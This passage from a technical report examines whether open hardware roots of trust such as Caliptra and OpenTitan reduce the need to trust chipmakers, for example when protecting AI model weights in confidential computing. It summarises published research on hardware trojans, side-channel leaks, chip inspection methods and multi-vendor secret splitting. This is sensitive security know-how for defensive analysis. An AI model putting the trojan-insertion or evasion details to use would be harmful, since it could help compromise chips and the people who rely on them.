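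Each certificate in the new versions carries two signatures, one from ECDSA on the P-384 curve and one from ML-DSA-87. An attacker who broke ECDSA still could not forge a certificate, provided the verifier checks both signatures. The ROM also checks firmware with ECDSA and a post-quantum scheme, either ML-DSA or LMS, an older scheme that relies only on hash functions. The manufacturer chooses which of the two to use. Unlike the older AMD chips, Caliptra has this check in its ROM from the start.

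The key-management system, called L.O.C.K., protects data at rest. Microsoft and Google developed it with the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Caliptra isolates the drive's encryption keys in hardware. Erasing a key makes the data encrypted with it unreadable, and the drive can prove that it has erased the key. A cloud provider could use this proof to show that it had destroyed a former customer's files. L.O.C.K. would not protect the developer's weights while a GPU was using them.

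CHIPS Alliance has since described version 2.2, which can load firmware over a USB connection and has more extensive tests.

### Four companies in charge

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022 at the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the code.

Anyone can use the Caliptra design under the Apache 2.0 licence, attend meetings and contribute after signing an agreement, but the four founding companies have kept the important decisions for themselves. They make up the technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a presentation with the same title as the specification. Three companies can therefore outvote the fourth, and any two can block a change. The committee also controls the project's governance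 and the use of the Caliptra trademark.

All four founding companies are American, so control of the standard design stays in the United States. But two of them sell processors and the other two buy them in very large numbers, which makes it harder for a chipmaker to add something that serves only its own interests. A European or Chinese company that distrusted the committee could copy the design and change it without permission, though it might lose the right to call the result Caliptra.

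### Which chips contain Caliptra?

After the launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted, based on conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require the design in all computing, networking and storage-controller chips for their data centres. In 2025 Bryankel reported "broad adoption" but named no products.

The clearest examples are chips that manage servers rather than run customers' programs. Almost every server has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs the fans and lets administrators control the machine remotely. ASPEED's next controller, the AST2700, includes Caliptra, according to *This is the ASPEED AST2700 Next-Gen BMC* by ServeTheHome, which saw one on a circuit board at the Computex trade show in 2025. QEMU, an open-source program that imitates hardware, has boot code for two revisions of the AST2700 that loads firmware through a Caliptra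 manifest. Working chips therefore exist, although a board at a trade show doesn't prove that ASPEED was selling them in quantity.

Other manufacturers have announced chips with Caliptra. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-control chips. Lattice (2026) introduced the AST1840, which it developed with ASPEED as a companion to the management controller, and says the chip's start-up functions use Caliptra 2.x. These announcements are evidence that the companies intend to sell chips with Caliptra, but not of how many servers have one.

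It is unclear whether any processor or GPU that now runs confidential workloads contains Caliptra. StorageReview reports that AMD's new Venice server processor has an enhanced root of trust with post-quantum algorithms. Caliptra also has such algorithms, and AMD is one of its founders, but AMD could have built the same features into its own closed design. A management controller with Caliptra would make the developer's server harder to tamper with, but her attestation report would still come from the processor, signed with a key that AMD or Intel certified.

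### OpenTitan's route to a Chromebook

Google began OpenTitan with several partners and launched it publicly in 2019. The project is hosted by lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge, and publishes its circuit design, boot code, documentation and tests. More than 275 people have contributed, and the project runs over 40,000 tests every night, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). These tests cover more than 90% of the design by the industry's usual measures, but exercising a part of the design doesn't guarantee that the tests check for every possible mistake in it.

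OpenTitan distinguishes the "silicon creator", which makes the chip, from the owner, which uses it. When the chip starts, the ROM checks the next stage, ROM_EXT, against the creator's public keys. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's firmware, restricts its access to sensitive functions and starts it.

OpenTitan's code guards against attackers who disturb the chip's power supply to make it skip a check. Ordinary programs store "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, which differ by a single bit. OpenTitan uses the hexadecimal values 739 and 1D4, so an attacker would have to flip eight particular bits to turn one into the other. It also repeats important comparisons in case a disturbance causes one to fail.

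An OpenTitan chip passes through a series of life-cycle states, which it records in write-once memory. A new chip starts in a locked raw state. The factory unlocks it for testing, then moves it to a development or production state. The production state closes the test and debugging ports. If a chip fails in use, its maker can put it into a return state that reopens the ports, but the chip first erases the owner's data. A final production state rules out a return, and a scrap state disables the chip permanently. No chip can go back to an earlier state, so a thief can't turn a production chip into a test chip to read its secrets.

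A chip's ownership can be transferred after production. The current owner signs a request to release the chip, and the new owner installs and activates its own keys. A company that buys used chips could use this process to stop the previous owner's firmware from running on them.

Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign the same firmware, so either can block the other. OpenTitan instead divides the firmware into layers. The owner can update its own layer at any time, which Google presents as an advantage over "co-signing", but the layer underneath needs only the creator's signature. Caliptra's rule therefore better protects an owner that fears the manufacturer could be compelled to sign malicious firmware. In principle, a large buyer could avoid this problem with OpenTitan by having its own chips made, which would make it the creator.

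Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first Earl Grey chips. Production began in 2025, and Google announced on March 4, 2026 that Chromebooks containing them were on sale. Google also said it was preparing to use OpenTitan in its data centres and expected to do so later that year. It is uncertain whether Google has done so. lowRISC (2026) in July and *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) in November mentioned only Chromebooks.

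Earl Grey can already check firmware with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme based on hash functions. Google calls it the first open-source root of trust on the market to do this. The chip lacks hardware for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, which its successor will use for secure boot and attestation.

The successor, Earl Grey 2, is still a design. lowRISC expects to publish the work through the first half of 2027 and has given no date for finished chips. Besides the new cryptography, it will have optional support for CHERI, a technology that attaches limits to each memory address a program uses. If a faulty program tries to read past the end of its own data, the hardware stops it. lowRISC says more than half of the software vulnerabilities people find with AI involve this kind of memory error.

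### What reviewers found in Caliptra

Microsoft commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review Caliptra in August and September 2023, before version 1.0 was ready. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the ROM, the first stage and the runtime program. The firm looked for ways to bypass the firmware check, leak the device secret or leave a measurement out of the report without anyone noticing. It also checked whether a chip in debug mode could still present a genuine manufacturer's certificate. It found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers addressed before NCC Group published its review in October.

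That review is now mainly of historical interest because later versions contain much more code and hardware. CHIPS Alliance says outside firms have audited the circuit design, boot code and firmware under the Open Compute Project's review programme, which NCC Group helped create. Other firms have used mathematical methods to check parts of the design.

The largest recent set of findings comes from Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that MacDonald and colleagues built to look for flaws in root-of-trust code. They first gave the agents a short description of what each project tries to protect and which parts it trusts. Without this description, an AI model might dismiss a missing permission check as harmless or report OpenTitan's repeated comparisons as a mistake. One agent then examined each file, another tried to refute the findings, and a third wrote a test to reproduce the flaws that survived.

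Maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security flaws in Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT, including 37 in Caliptra's runtime program. The total is a poor measure of how many products are in danger, because it includes missing safeguards as well as directly exploitable flaws, and the researchers did not demonstrate attacks on real chips. In an older flaw, Caliptra's runtime program accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had permission, which could let an unprivileged part of the chip read or write memory it should not reach.

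More flaws probably remain. Mjolnir found 17 of 34 known flaws in Caliptra with the best model. In five scans with a cheaper model, 16 of 25 issues turned up only once. The project now runs Mjolnir on proposed changes to three code repositories, which should catch some mistakes before they reach a chip. This is especially valuable for the ROM and the circuits, which nobody can repair after manufacture.

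MacDonald and colleagues were not strictly outsiders, since Lundin works on Caliptra and three of the others did the work while at Google. But anyone can now repeat their work, because the code they tested and Mjolnir itself are public.

### Can an attacker read the post-quantum keys?

Unlike Intel and AMD, CHIPS Alliance includes physical attacks in its threat model, except those that involve opening the chip's package. Caliptra keeps its keys in a dedicated store inside the chip, so the TEE.fail method of reading external memory should not reach them. Customers' data in that memory would be as exposed as it is without Caliptra.

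A different kind of attack measures a chip's power use while it computes, because the power varies slightly with the data. Designers can defend against this by masking, which splits a secret number s into two random-looking parts:

s = (s₀ + s₁) mod q

Here q is a fixed number. The chip computes with the two parts separately, and measuring either one alone reveals nothing about the secret s. If a wire in the circuit carries a value that depends on both parts, its power use might reveal s.

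Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, Adams Bridge, masks only some of its calculations. It protects others by shuffling the order of operations, which makes measurements harder to interpret, as *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) explains. Researchers have questioned whether this is enough. In 2025 Karabulut and Azarderakhsh published the first power analysis of the original accelerator, and Saarinen found from the circuit design that the accelerator did not split the signing key as fully as it should, as *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) recounts.

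*Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) used software to trace which wires depend on both parts of a secret. In one module of the newer accelerator, a first pass flagged 363 wires. A more precise analysis proved 198 safe and left 165 for the designers to examine. The method is deliberately cautious, so some or all of the 165 may be harmless. It also ignores some physical effects that can leak information in a real chip. Others have reported weak spots in Caliptra, some of which its developers regard as intentional trade-offs.

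An attacker would need physical access to the chip to take such measurements, and they would be harder to take because Caliptra is a tiny part of a large, electrically noisy processor. Even with the ML-DSA key, the attacker could not deceive a verifier that also checks the ECDSA signature. The weakness would become more serious if somebody broke ECDSA, which is what the ML-DSA signature is meant to protect against.

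### Tests on OpenTitan's finished chips

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute with a certified hardware laboratory, has tested OpenTitan chips rather than only the design. It worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton on engineering samples and production chips, and assumed a strong attacker. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the work led to "several hardening measures" and better testing tools. The institute has since joined the project as a security testing partner and plans to measure power use, disturb the chips' operation and examine secure boot.

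The announcement does not list individual weaknesses or their severity, so a buyer learns only that capable specialists examined the chip and that the project acted on their advice. The institute says the improvements benefit future versions of the chip as well as future deployments. Some of them may therefore require new circuits, which the Chromebooks already on sale would not have.

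## Does an open design remove the need to trust the manufacturer?

An open design does not remove the need to trust the manufacturer. Outsiders can study the design, but nobody can yet confirm that a finished server processor matches it. The manufacturer also keeps the keys that certify the chip and sign its firmware. And an open root of trust is only a small part of the processor that protects the developer's weights.

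### From published design to finished chip

Caliptra's published source describes the circuit in a language that resembles computer code. If AMD built Caliptra into a future server processor, several companies would help turn that description into a chip, and someone could change the circuit at each step.

| Step | What happens | Who could interfere | What check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Software translates the description into logic gates | The chipmaker or the software's maker | A program can test whether the gates do what the description says |
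| Layout | Software places the gates and draws the wires between them | The chipmaker, a contractor or the software's maker | A program can compare the layout with the list of gates |
| Fabrication | The foundry prints the layout onto silicon | Foundry staff, or someone who intercepts the layout file | Electrical tests and microscope images |
| Packaging | A factory tests the chips and seals them in packages | Someone who substitutes another chip | Electrical tests and the markings on the package |
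| Writing secrets | Equipment burns keys and settings into fuses | Whoever runs the equipment | The manufacturer's certificate, which can't show who else has a copy of the key |

The checks on synthesis and layout mainly help the chipmaker, because outsiders rarely get the files needed to repeat them. Layouts contain the foundry's confidential information about the parts it can make. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) reports that this information is now open for some foundry technologies but not for the advanced ones, and that commercial design software still clearly outperforms open-source tools. With open tools and open foundry data, third parties could repeat every step up to fabrication and compare the results, much as they can with a reproducible software build.

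Even if a chip contains a perfect copy of Caliptra, the factory could burn the fingerprint of a different signing key into its fuses. The chip would then accept code signed with that key, though a careful verifier could notice the wrong key in the chip's certificates.

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a circuit. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, published by NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate the danger at 10 if everyone involved in making a chip conspires to insert one. The rating falls to 8 if the foundry, which manufactures the chip, is not part of the conspiracy, and to 6 if the designer is not. They consider the designer more dangerous because the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers will never hit, while the foundry has to squeeze extra parts into a finished layout.

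These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they support open designs, since publishing a design lets others inspect the designer's work. However, researchers have shown that a foundry may need to add very little, or nothing at all, to compromise a chip.

### Changes that a foundry could hide

Foundries add small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors can permanently hold a gate's output at one value, without adding or moving any part or wire.

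They applied the idea to the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. With most of its internal state fixed, the generator's output depended on only 32 random bits but still passed NIST's statistical tests. An attacker with an ordinary computer could quickly try all of the about 4.3 billion (2³²) possibilities. The altered version also passed the generator's built-in self-test, because it produced the short checksum that the test expects. The team studied the change in the design and did not make such a chip.

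Becker and colleagues assumed that inspectors could not see dopants. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an electron microscope can distinguish them once a laboratory strips the chip down to the layer where the wires meet the transistors. Their test chip used a 180-nanometre process, very coarse by today's standards. The method needs up to four times the usual magnification, so up to 16 times as many images. They estimated that a small encryption circuit of 15,000 gates takes 77 images at the usual magnification, so a full dopant check could take about 1,200. At the same rate, Caliptra's 1.64 million gates would take about 135,000.

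For *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues manufactured a processor containing a trojan. They started from the finished layout of the OR1200, an open-source processor, and added a tiny analogue circuit in an empty space. The circuit collects a little electric charge whenever a particular wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away, but a program written for the purpose can build up enough charge to trigger the circuit, which then gives that program full control of the processor.

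The attack worked on all ten chips the team tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary programs never triggered it. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. In simulations, it used at most half a microwatt. The team's power measurements of the whole processor varied by three microwatts, so a power test would not have revealed the trojan.

Yang and colleagues point out that a public specification makes it easier for an attacker to find the right wires. This is a real drawback of openness, but probably a small one, because standard software can recover the list of gates from a layout.

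The most recent example needs no new parts. Designers build chips from a library of "standard cells", each performing a simple logical function. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found cells with opposite functions that look the same in electron microscope images. For instance, one passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it.

Researchers designed a hardware trojan for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre layout gave every program full privileges without moving any wires. They did not manufacture the altered core, but they used images of the same cells from other chips to determine what an inspector would see. This crude trojan would become apparent as soon as a program did something it had no permission to do. A version activated only by a secret trigger would need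 many more swaps.

Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had found a hardware trojan outside academic research. A chipmaker that wanted to deceive one customer would have little reason to build a trojan, since it could sign a false certificate in minutes. Altering silicon takes months of preparation and leaves evidence in every affected chip. A trojan makes more sense for someone who can influence the foundry but has no access to the chipmaker's keys.

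### Destroying a chip to inspect it

In 2023, researchers in Bochum compared electron microscope images of four chips with their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so they changed the design files and searched for the differences. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that they found 37 of 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

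Dorschel and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, have since found all 40 changes with a better method. But those changes did not include the swaps that are hardest to detect. The 28-nanometre library contains five pairs of cells that the researchers cannot tell apart with this method, and better images of the same kind would not help, because the cells in each pair have identical visible features.

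Designers can avoid most of this problem. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types involved from their Ibex layout, chip area grew by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert an excluded cell, but that cell would no longer look like the one it replaced. The researchers expect smaller technologies to have more lookalikes. Current server processors and GPUs use much finer technologies than 28 nanometres, so results from the Bochum chips probably overstate what an inspector could find in current hardware.

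Even a perfect inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can only test a sample and run her work on the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry might alter only part of a batch. If it altered one chip in a hundred, an inspector would have to destroy about 300 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding a bad one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Another approach is to build the detector into the chip. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) reported in *TPAD* that they caught 99.998% of the trojans they emulated on test chips. That figure applies only to trojans that require no detailed knowledge of the design, and an open design gives attackers much of that knowledge.

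### Looking through the back of a chip

Hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a way to inspect a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can see through the back of a chip already on a circuit board. The method described in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) uses light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres.

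The wavelength limits how much the camera can see:

smallest visible detail ≈ wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It can't exceed 1 in air, so the smallest visible detail is more than 500 nanometres across. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's bunniestudios blog, the camera has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130-nanometre chip. On a 22-nanometre chip, a gate can be as small as a few pixels, and Huang can only rule out additions of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit.

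| Feature | Infrared camera (chip survives) | Electron microscope (chip destroyed) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory blocks and processor cores | Visible | Visible |
| Individual gates | Countable at 130 nm, only roughly at 22 nm | Visible, but some opposite gates look alike |
| Wires above the lowest layer | Mostly invisible | Visible if the laboratory strips and images each layer |
| Changed dopants | Invisible | Visible with many more images |

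Huang therefore wants to combine the camera with a scan chain, a test circuit that loads values into a chip's registers and reads out the results. A scan chain can check the wiring that the camera misses. A malicious chip could detect the test and return correct results until the test ended, but it would need extra gates, and the camera limits how many could go unnoticed. Manufacturers currently keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before they sell the chip.

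A secure computer can remove any foreign code by erasing all its memory at start-up, but this works only if none of the memory is hidden from it. A dishonest designer could add a few kilobytes that respond only to a secret sequence of commands. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, May 2026) examines this problem on the Baochip-1x, a mostly open-source 22-nanometre chip that he helped design.

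The camera shows every block of memory, and the circuits at the edge of a block reveal how many columns it has, so an added block or column would be obvious. The camera can't show rows or individual bits. Adding a row would normally make the surrounding circuits visibly larger, but someone at the foundry with permission to redesign the memory might disguise it. Huang calls detection in that case "a coin toss", though he thinks detection is probable at 22 nanometres.

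After Huang's inspection, an attacker could hide only a few dozen bytes of memory, down from several kilobytes. That is too little for most malicious programs, but a strong encryption key needs only 32 bytes. Huang accepts that a hidden row of memory might hold a copy of a key, but adds that the attacker would also have to hide the circuitry that uses it.

The method suits small security chips whose makers leave the back exposed and preferably polished. On a 22-nanometre chip, it might still miss a trojan like the one in *A2*, which can be as small as a single gate and would stay idle during an electrical test. The method would reveal far less about the developer's server processor, which has much smaller gates and sits under a metal lid. X-ray techniques can map a chip's wiring in three dimensions without damaging it, but they are slow and only a few physics laboratories can use them.

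### What an open root of trust leaves closed

Now suppose that every inspection succeeded and the Caliptra block in the developer's server was exactly as published. It would prove which firmware the processor had loaded. Other parts of the processor would still have to keep the provider out of her virtual machine:

- **Memory encryption.** A separate circuit encrypts her data on its way to memory. If it used a predictable key, Caliptra's reports would look the same.
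- **Microcode.** Caliptra could measure an update to the microcode without making the code any easier to read.
- **TEE firmware.** The firmware of AMD's Secure Processor and Intel's start-up checks would stay mostly closed.
- **The cores, caches and internal network.** These handle her weights unencrypted and enforce the rules about who may read what.
- **The GPU.** Its firmware would stay closed too.

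The Caliptra block takes up less than one square millimetre, while NVIDIA's H100 GPU covers 814. Even if NVIDIA added Caliptra to a chip of that size, more than 99.8% of the silicon would be no more open than before.

The Fabricked attack worked on genuine AMD firmware, so even an honest root of trust would not have revealed it.

### Who holds the keys?

A manufacturer that publishes its chip design must still keep its signing keys secret, because anyone who had them could forge a chip's identity. If AMD built Caliptra into a processor, AMD would still certify each chip and sign all its firmware, open and closed.

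*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that governments that want to monitor each other's AI chips would have to confirm both that the silicon matches the design and that the design has no backdoor. They would also have to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates, which seems to require a secure way to revoke the designer's signing keys.

A company that buys its own servers could use Caliptra's owner signature to block altered Caliptra firmware, but the signature wouldn't block a false certificate. It also doesn't cover the closed firmware elsewhere in the processor, unless the manufacturer requires an owner signature for that firmware too.

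### How much does openness help?

The best argument for open designs is that they let outsiders find the manufacturer's mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues could find dozens of flaws in Caliptra and OpenTitan because the code was public, whereas the Zurich researchers gave up on Intel's start-up checks because they were secret. Manufacturers that use the same block can also share repairs, although they share any flaw that reviewers miss. An open design also gives inspectors something to compare with the finished chip.

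An open design also gives customers a way to avoid a manufacturer they distrust. A European company that distrusted the American chipmakers could build the same root of trust into its own chip and hold the keys itself. This would save it years of work on the root of trust, but it would still have to design or license the rest of the processor and find a foundry. Its customers would then have to trust the company and the foundry.

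The opposing argument is that an open design does not prevent the most practical attacks, because a government that compels AMD's cooperation, or a thief with AMD's root key, could use a false certificate without a real chip.

Both arguments are right, but about different failures. Open designs help most against a careless manufacturer. They also help against a designer who hides a backdoor in the published part, because it would have to escape the notice of everyone who reads the source. They help much less against a dishonest foundry, and almost not at all against a false certificate. A company that fears a compelled chipmaker more than a careless one would gain more from a second, independent party whose approval an attacker would also need.

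## Can trust be spread over several vendors?

A user can spread trust over several vendors to store a secret or approve its release. Doing this for a large AI model while it runs is much harder, because the GPU needs the weights unencrypted. The benefit also depends on how independently the vendors fail, and the main chipmakers share several weaknesses.

| Approach | What an attacker needs besides one chipmaker's root key | Main cost |
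|---|---|---|
| Split the secret over several makers' chips | A way into the other makers' chips too | Recovery can depend on every vendor, and computing on split data is slow |
| Add a second root that the customer controls | A certificate from that root | Another security chip and certificate authority to manage |
| Have an organisation vouch for its machines | Nothing, though a key stolen from a single chip is no longer enough | Customers must trust the organisation's physical security |
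| Publish all approved software in a log | Control of enough machines to catch the intended user | The operator has to publish its software, and outsiders have to read it |

### Splitting a secret

The simplest way to split a secret uses a random number r of the same length:

share 1 = secret ⊕ r

share 2 = r

Either share alone looks random, but combining them with ⊕ recovers the secret. If one share is in an Intel TEE and the other in an AMD TEE, a thief with Intel's root key can get only the Intel share.

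The messaging app Signal built a more elaborate version, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), for users who lose their phones. SVR3 uses Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's, and Amazon's own isolation system, Nitro, on Amazon's (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024, *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*).

1. The user's phone asks all three services for attestation reports and checks them.
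2. It splits the user's encryption key so that recovery requires both her PIN and an answer from each service.
3. If she loses the phone, she confirms her number by text message on a new one and enters the PIN.
4. The new phone checks the three services again and combines their answers.

The services never learn the PIN or whether a guess was right. They delete their data after a fixed number of guesses, because a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. An attacker who wants unlimited guesses has to break all three kinds of hardware.

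SVR3 costs a quarter of a cent per user per year, and a recovery takes about a third of a second, but all three services must be working. Signal accepts this drawback, and its developers write that they would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Most users would lose nothing if the secrets were discarded, because their phones keep a copy of the key.

By July 2024, Signal had rolled out part of SVR3 to millions of users. It may have dropped the system since then. In January 2025, Signal removed a "deprecated" field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, but the removal could also reflect a change in how the app connects.

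### Shares that expire

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to have working attacks on all three systems at once, because vendors patch flaws when they learn of them. This assumption does not cover an attacker who steals the shares one at a time without being noticed, for example the Intel share in March and the AMD share in June.

Refreshing the shares makes this harder. The servers agree on a new random number z and both apply it:

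(share 1 ⊕ z) ⊕ (share 2 ⊕ z) = secret

If the servers replace their shares between March and June, the secret stays the same, but a share stolen in March can't be combined with one stolen in June to recover it. The servers also have to delete their old shares.

In *TeeDAO*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a group of servers that use Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. The group admits and expels members by a vote that relies on attestation reports and the chipmakers' revocation lists. It tolerates the failure of just under a third of its members, or 20 out of 61.

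Xu and colleagues assume that different TEEs require different attacks, but Intel makes two of their three types, and both depend on the same Intel root key. If each type made up a third of the servers, about 40 of the 61 would depend on Intel. The group could survive the complete failure of any one chipmaker only if none supplied more than 20 servers, which would require at least four independent chipmakers.

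### Computing without putting the secret together

Storing shares takes few resources, but most programs need the whole secret to use it. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by letting several servers calculate a result while each has access only to its own share.

*CoVault* (De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to analyse personal data on pairs of Google cloud machines, one with Intel TDX and the other with AMD SEV-SNP. People's devices split each record before uploading it. One machine then turns the calculation into an encrypted form called a garbled circuit, and the other evaluates it without learning the values. The machines then swap roles and repeat the process so that they can detect cheating. The data stays confidential if either Intel's or AMD's protection holds, except that a cheating machine could learn a single bit.

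The computing overhead is high. Intermediate data takes up 256 times as much space as usual. De Viti and colleagues tested up to 22 pairs of processor cores and estimated that tracking epidemic contacts in a country of 80 million people would take about one pair for every 30,000 people. Closing the one-bit leak would multiply the computing resources needed for their example query by about 12.

The two machines also exchange so much data that they have to be in the same data centre. De Viti and colleagues argue that using different chipmakers keeps the machines independent. That is reasonable for a stolen root key or a software flaw, but the data centre's owner has physical access to both.

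### A second root under the customer's control

A customer can also keep the ordinary attestation report and require another signature with it. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, has published a scheme based on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap, standard security chip already in many servers.

1. The server's TPM creates a key pair and never releases the private half.
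2. A certificate authority chosen by the customer, which may be her own, certifies the public half.
3. When a confidential virtual machine starts, a virtual TPM in its protected memory creates a further key. The physical TPM and the certificate authority together certify it.
4. The virtual TPM measures the software that the machine loads and signs a report.
5. The relying party follows this report's certificates to the authority she chose, compares the measurements with the expected values, and checks the chipmaker's report as usual.

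An attacker with Intel's root key could still forge the Intel report on an ordinary computer, but he would have no certificate for the TPM report. The relying party has to require both reports, because if she accepts either one alone, the attacker can forge whichever is easier.

The scheme doesn't protect against altered firmware on the real server, because firmware that can read the virtual machine's memory can also read the virtual TPM's key. The request in the third step also passes through the hypervisor, and CNCF does not explain how the physical TPM would detect a key request forged by a malicious host. The scheme was in production on Hygon's CSV when CNCF described it, while versions for AMD and Intel were still in development.

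The security company Distrust applies a similar rule in EnclaveOS, an operating system for sensitive servers. Its users should assume a machine is compromised unless two separate attestation systems agree on the measurements. The prototype runs only on Amazon's cloud. Distrust concedes that using different processors does not protect a secret that is already on a processor whose security has been broken.

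Phala, the blockchain company behind dstack, proposes moving the second root into software. A group of servers would jointly hold the master keys and give an application its own keys once its machine passes attestation. A thief would typically have to control two-thirds of the group to get the master keys. If a processor line proved insecure, the group could ban it and move the applications elsewhere without losing their keys. But all the servers would check a machine using the same report from its chipmaker, so a single forged report could pass every check.

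### Vouching for where a machine is

Attacks like TEE.fail give customers a reason to ask who physically controls a machine. In TEE Anchor, Sakurai's scheme from September 2026, an organisation answers that question for its own machines.

1. The organisation checks a genuine report or certificate from each machine and reads the chip's permanent identifier.
2. It signs a certificate that contains the identifier and publishes it.
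3. The relying party checks the chipmaker's report in the usual way.
4. She compares the identifier in that evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.

The extra check takes about five milliseconds and works for Intel, AMD and Arm designs. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate immediately, without waiting for the chipmaker.

This stops an attacker who has extracted a key from a server in his garage, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which is not on the organisation's list. The list does not stop somebody with Intel's root key, who could certify a new key under a listed identifier. Sakurai could have had the organisation sign each chip's public key instead, which would expose the substitution, but those keys change with every security update.

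Sakurai also assumes that the organisation guards its machines. A developer who distrusts her cloud provider gains little from that provider's signature, although the signature rules out attackers who have never been inside the provider's buildings.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a standard format for the owner's signed statement, but only for SGX and TDX. Intel now ships the scheme with its DCAP tools, according to Sakurai.

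*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes using the cloud provider's TPM. The provider certifies the TPM's key, and the verifier checks that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine describe the same system. This takes longer, about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group, sends witnesses to inspect machines and adds a machine to its register only after a majority vote. The Alliance can cover a provider that refuses to sign anything, but inspecting every processor in person does not scale.

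Some clouds already provide a signature of this kind. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Microsoft's and Amazon's attestation shows that a machine is in their clouds, while Google had no equivalent for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Secret Network, one of the blockchains affected by the WireTap attack, now lets servers on Microsoft's cloud join automatically. Other servers need manual approval or a vote.

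### Public logs and hidden users

A company that controls its own servers could give one user special software that copies her data. A public log makes this harder to hide. The company publishes a fingerprint of every program it runs, and users' devices won't send data to a server unless its attested software is in the log.

The log combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains:

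parent = Hash(left ‖ right)

Changing or removing any entry changes the final fingerprint. The company can prove that a program is among about a million entries (2²⁰) by supplying 20 fingerprints. It could still show different logs to different people, so users or independent monitors need to compare the final fingerprints they receive.

Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes the service as combining hardware attestation, published software images and "stateless" processing, which means the servers don't keep a user's data after they answer. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Another company relays the request to hide the user's internet address, and the request doesn't identify the user's account.

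Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so the log adds public scrutiny but no second vendor. Someone with Apple's keys could forge a report containing an approved fingerprint. Hiding users' identities limits the harm, because the forger cannot direct a particular user to his own server.

As an illustration, suppose that an attacker controls one server in 1,000 and each request goes to a random server. A single request from his target has a 0.1% chance of reaching him. After 693 requests, his chance of having received at least one is about half:

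1 − 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5

Even then, he might not know which request was hers unless its contents identified her. He could improve his chances by taking over more servers, but he would be more likely to be discovered.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) makes a similar argument for a system that analyses data from many people's devices. The system's privacy guarantee fails only if the chipmaker's protection fails and someone also compromises the rest of the platform. However, a state with power over both the chipmaker and the platform could cause both failures.

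These measures suit a service with millions of interchangeable users. The developer can publish her software in a log, but she can't hide among other customers, because she has rented a particular server and only she is uploading those weights.

A public log of chip certificates could reveal a second certificate for the same chip. Browser makers began requiring such logs for website certificates after certificate failures such as DigiNotar, which let site owners notice false ones. None of the three chipmakers is known to run a log of chip certificates, and such a log would not expose a chipmaker that used the chip's real private key.

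### When two vendors fail together

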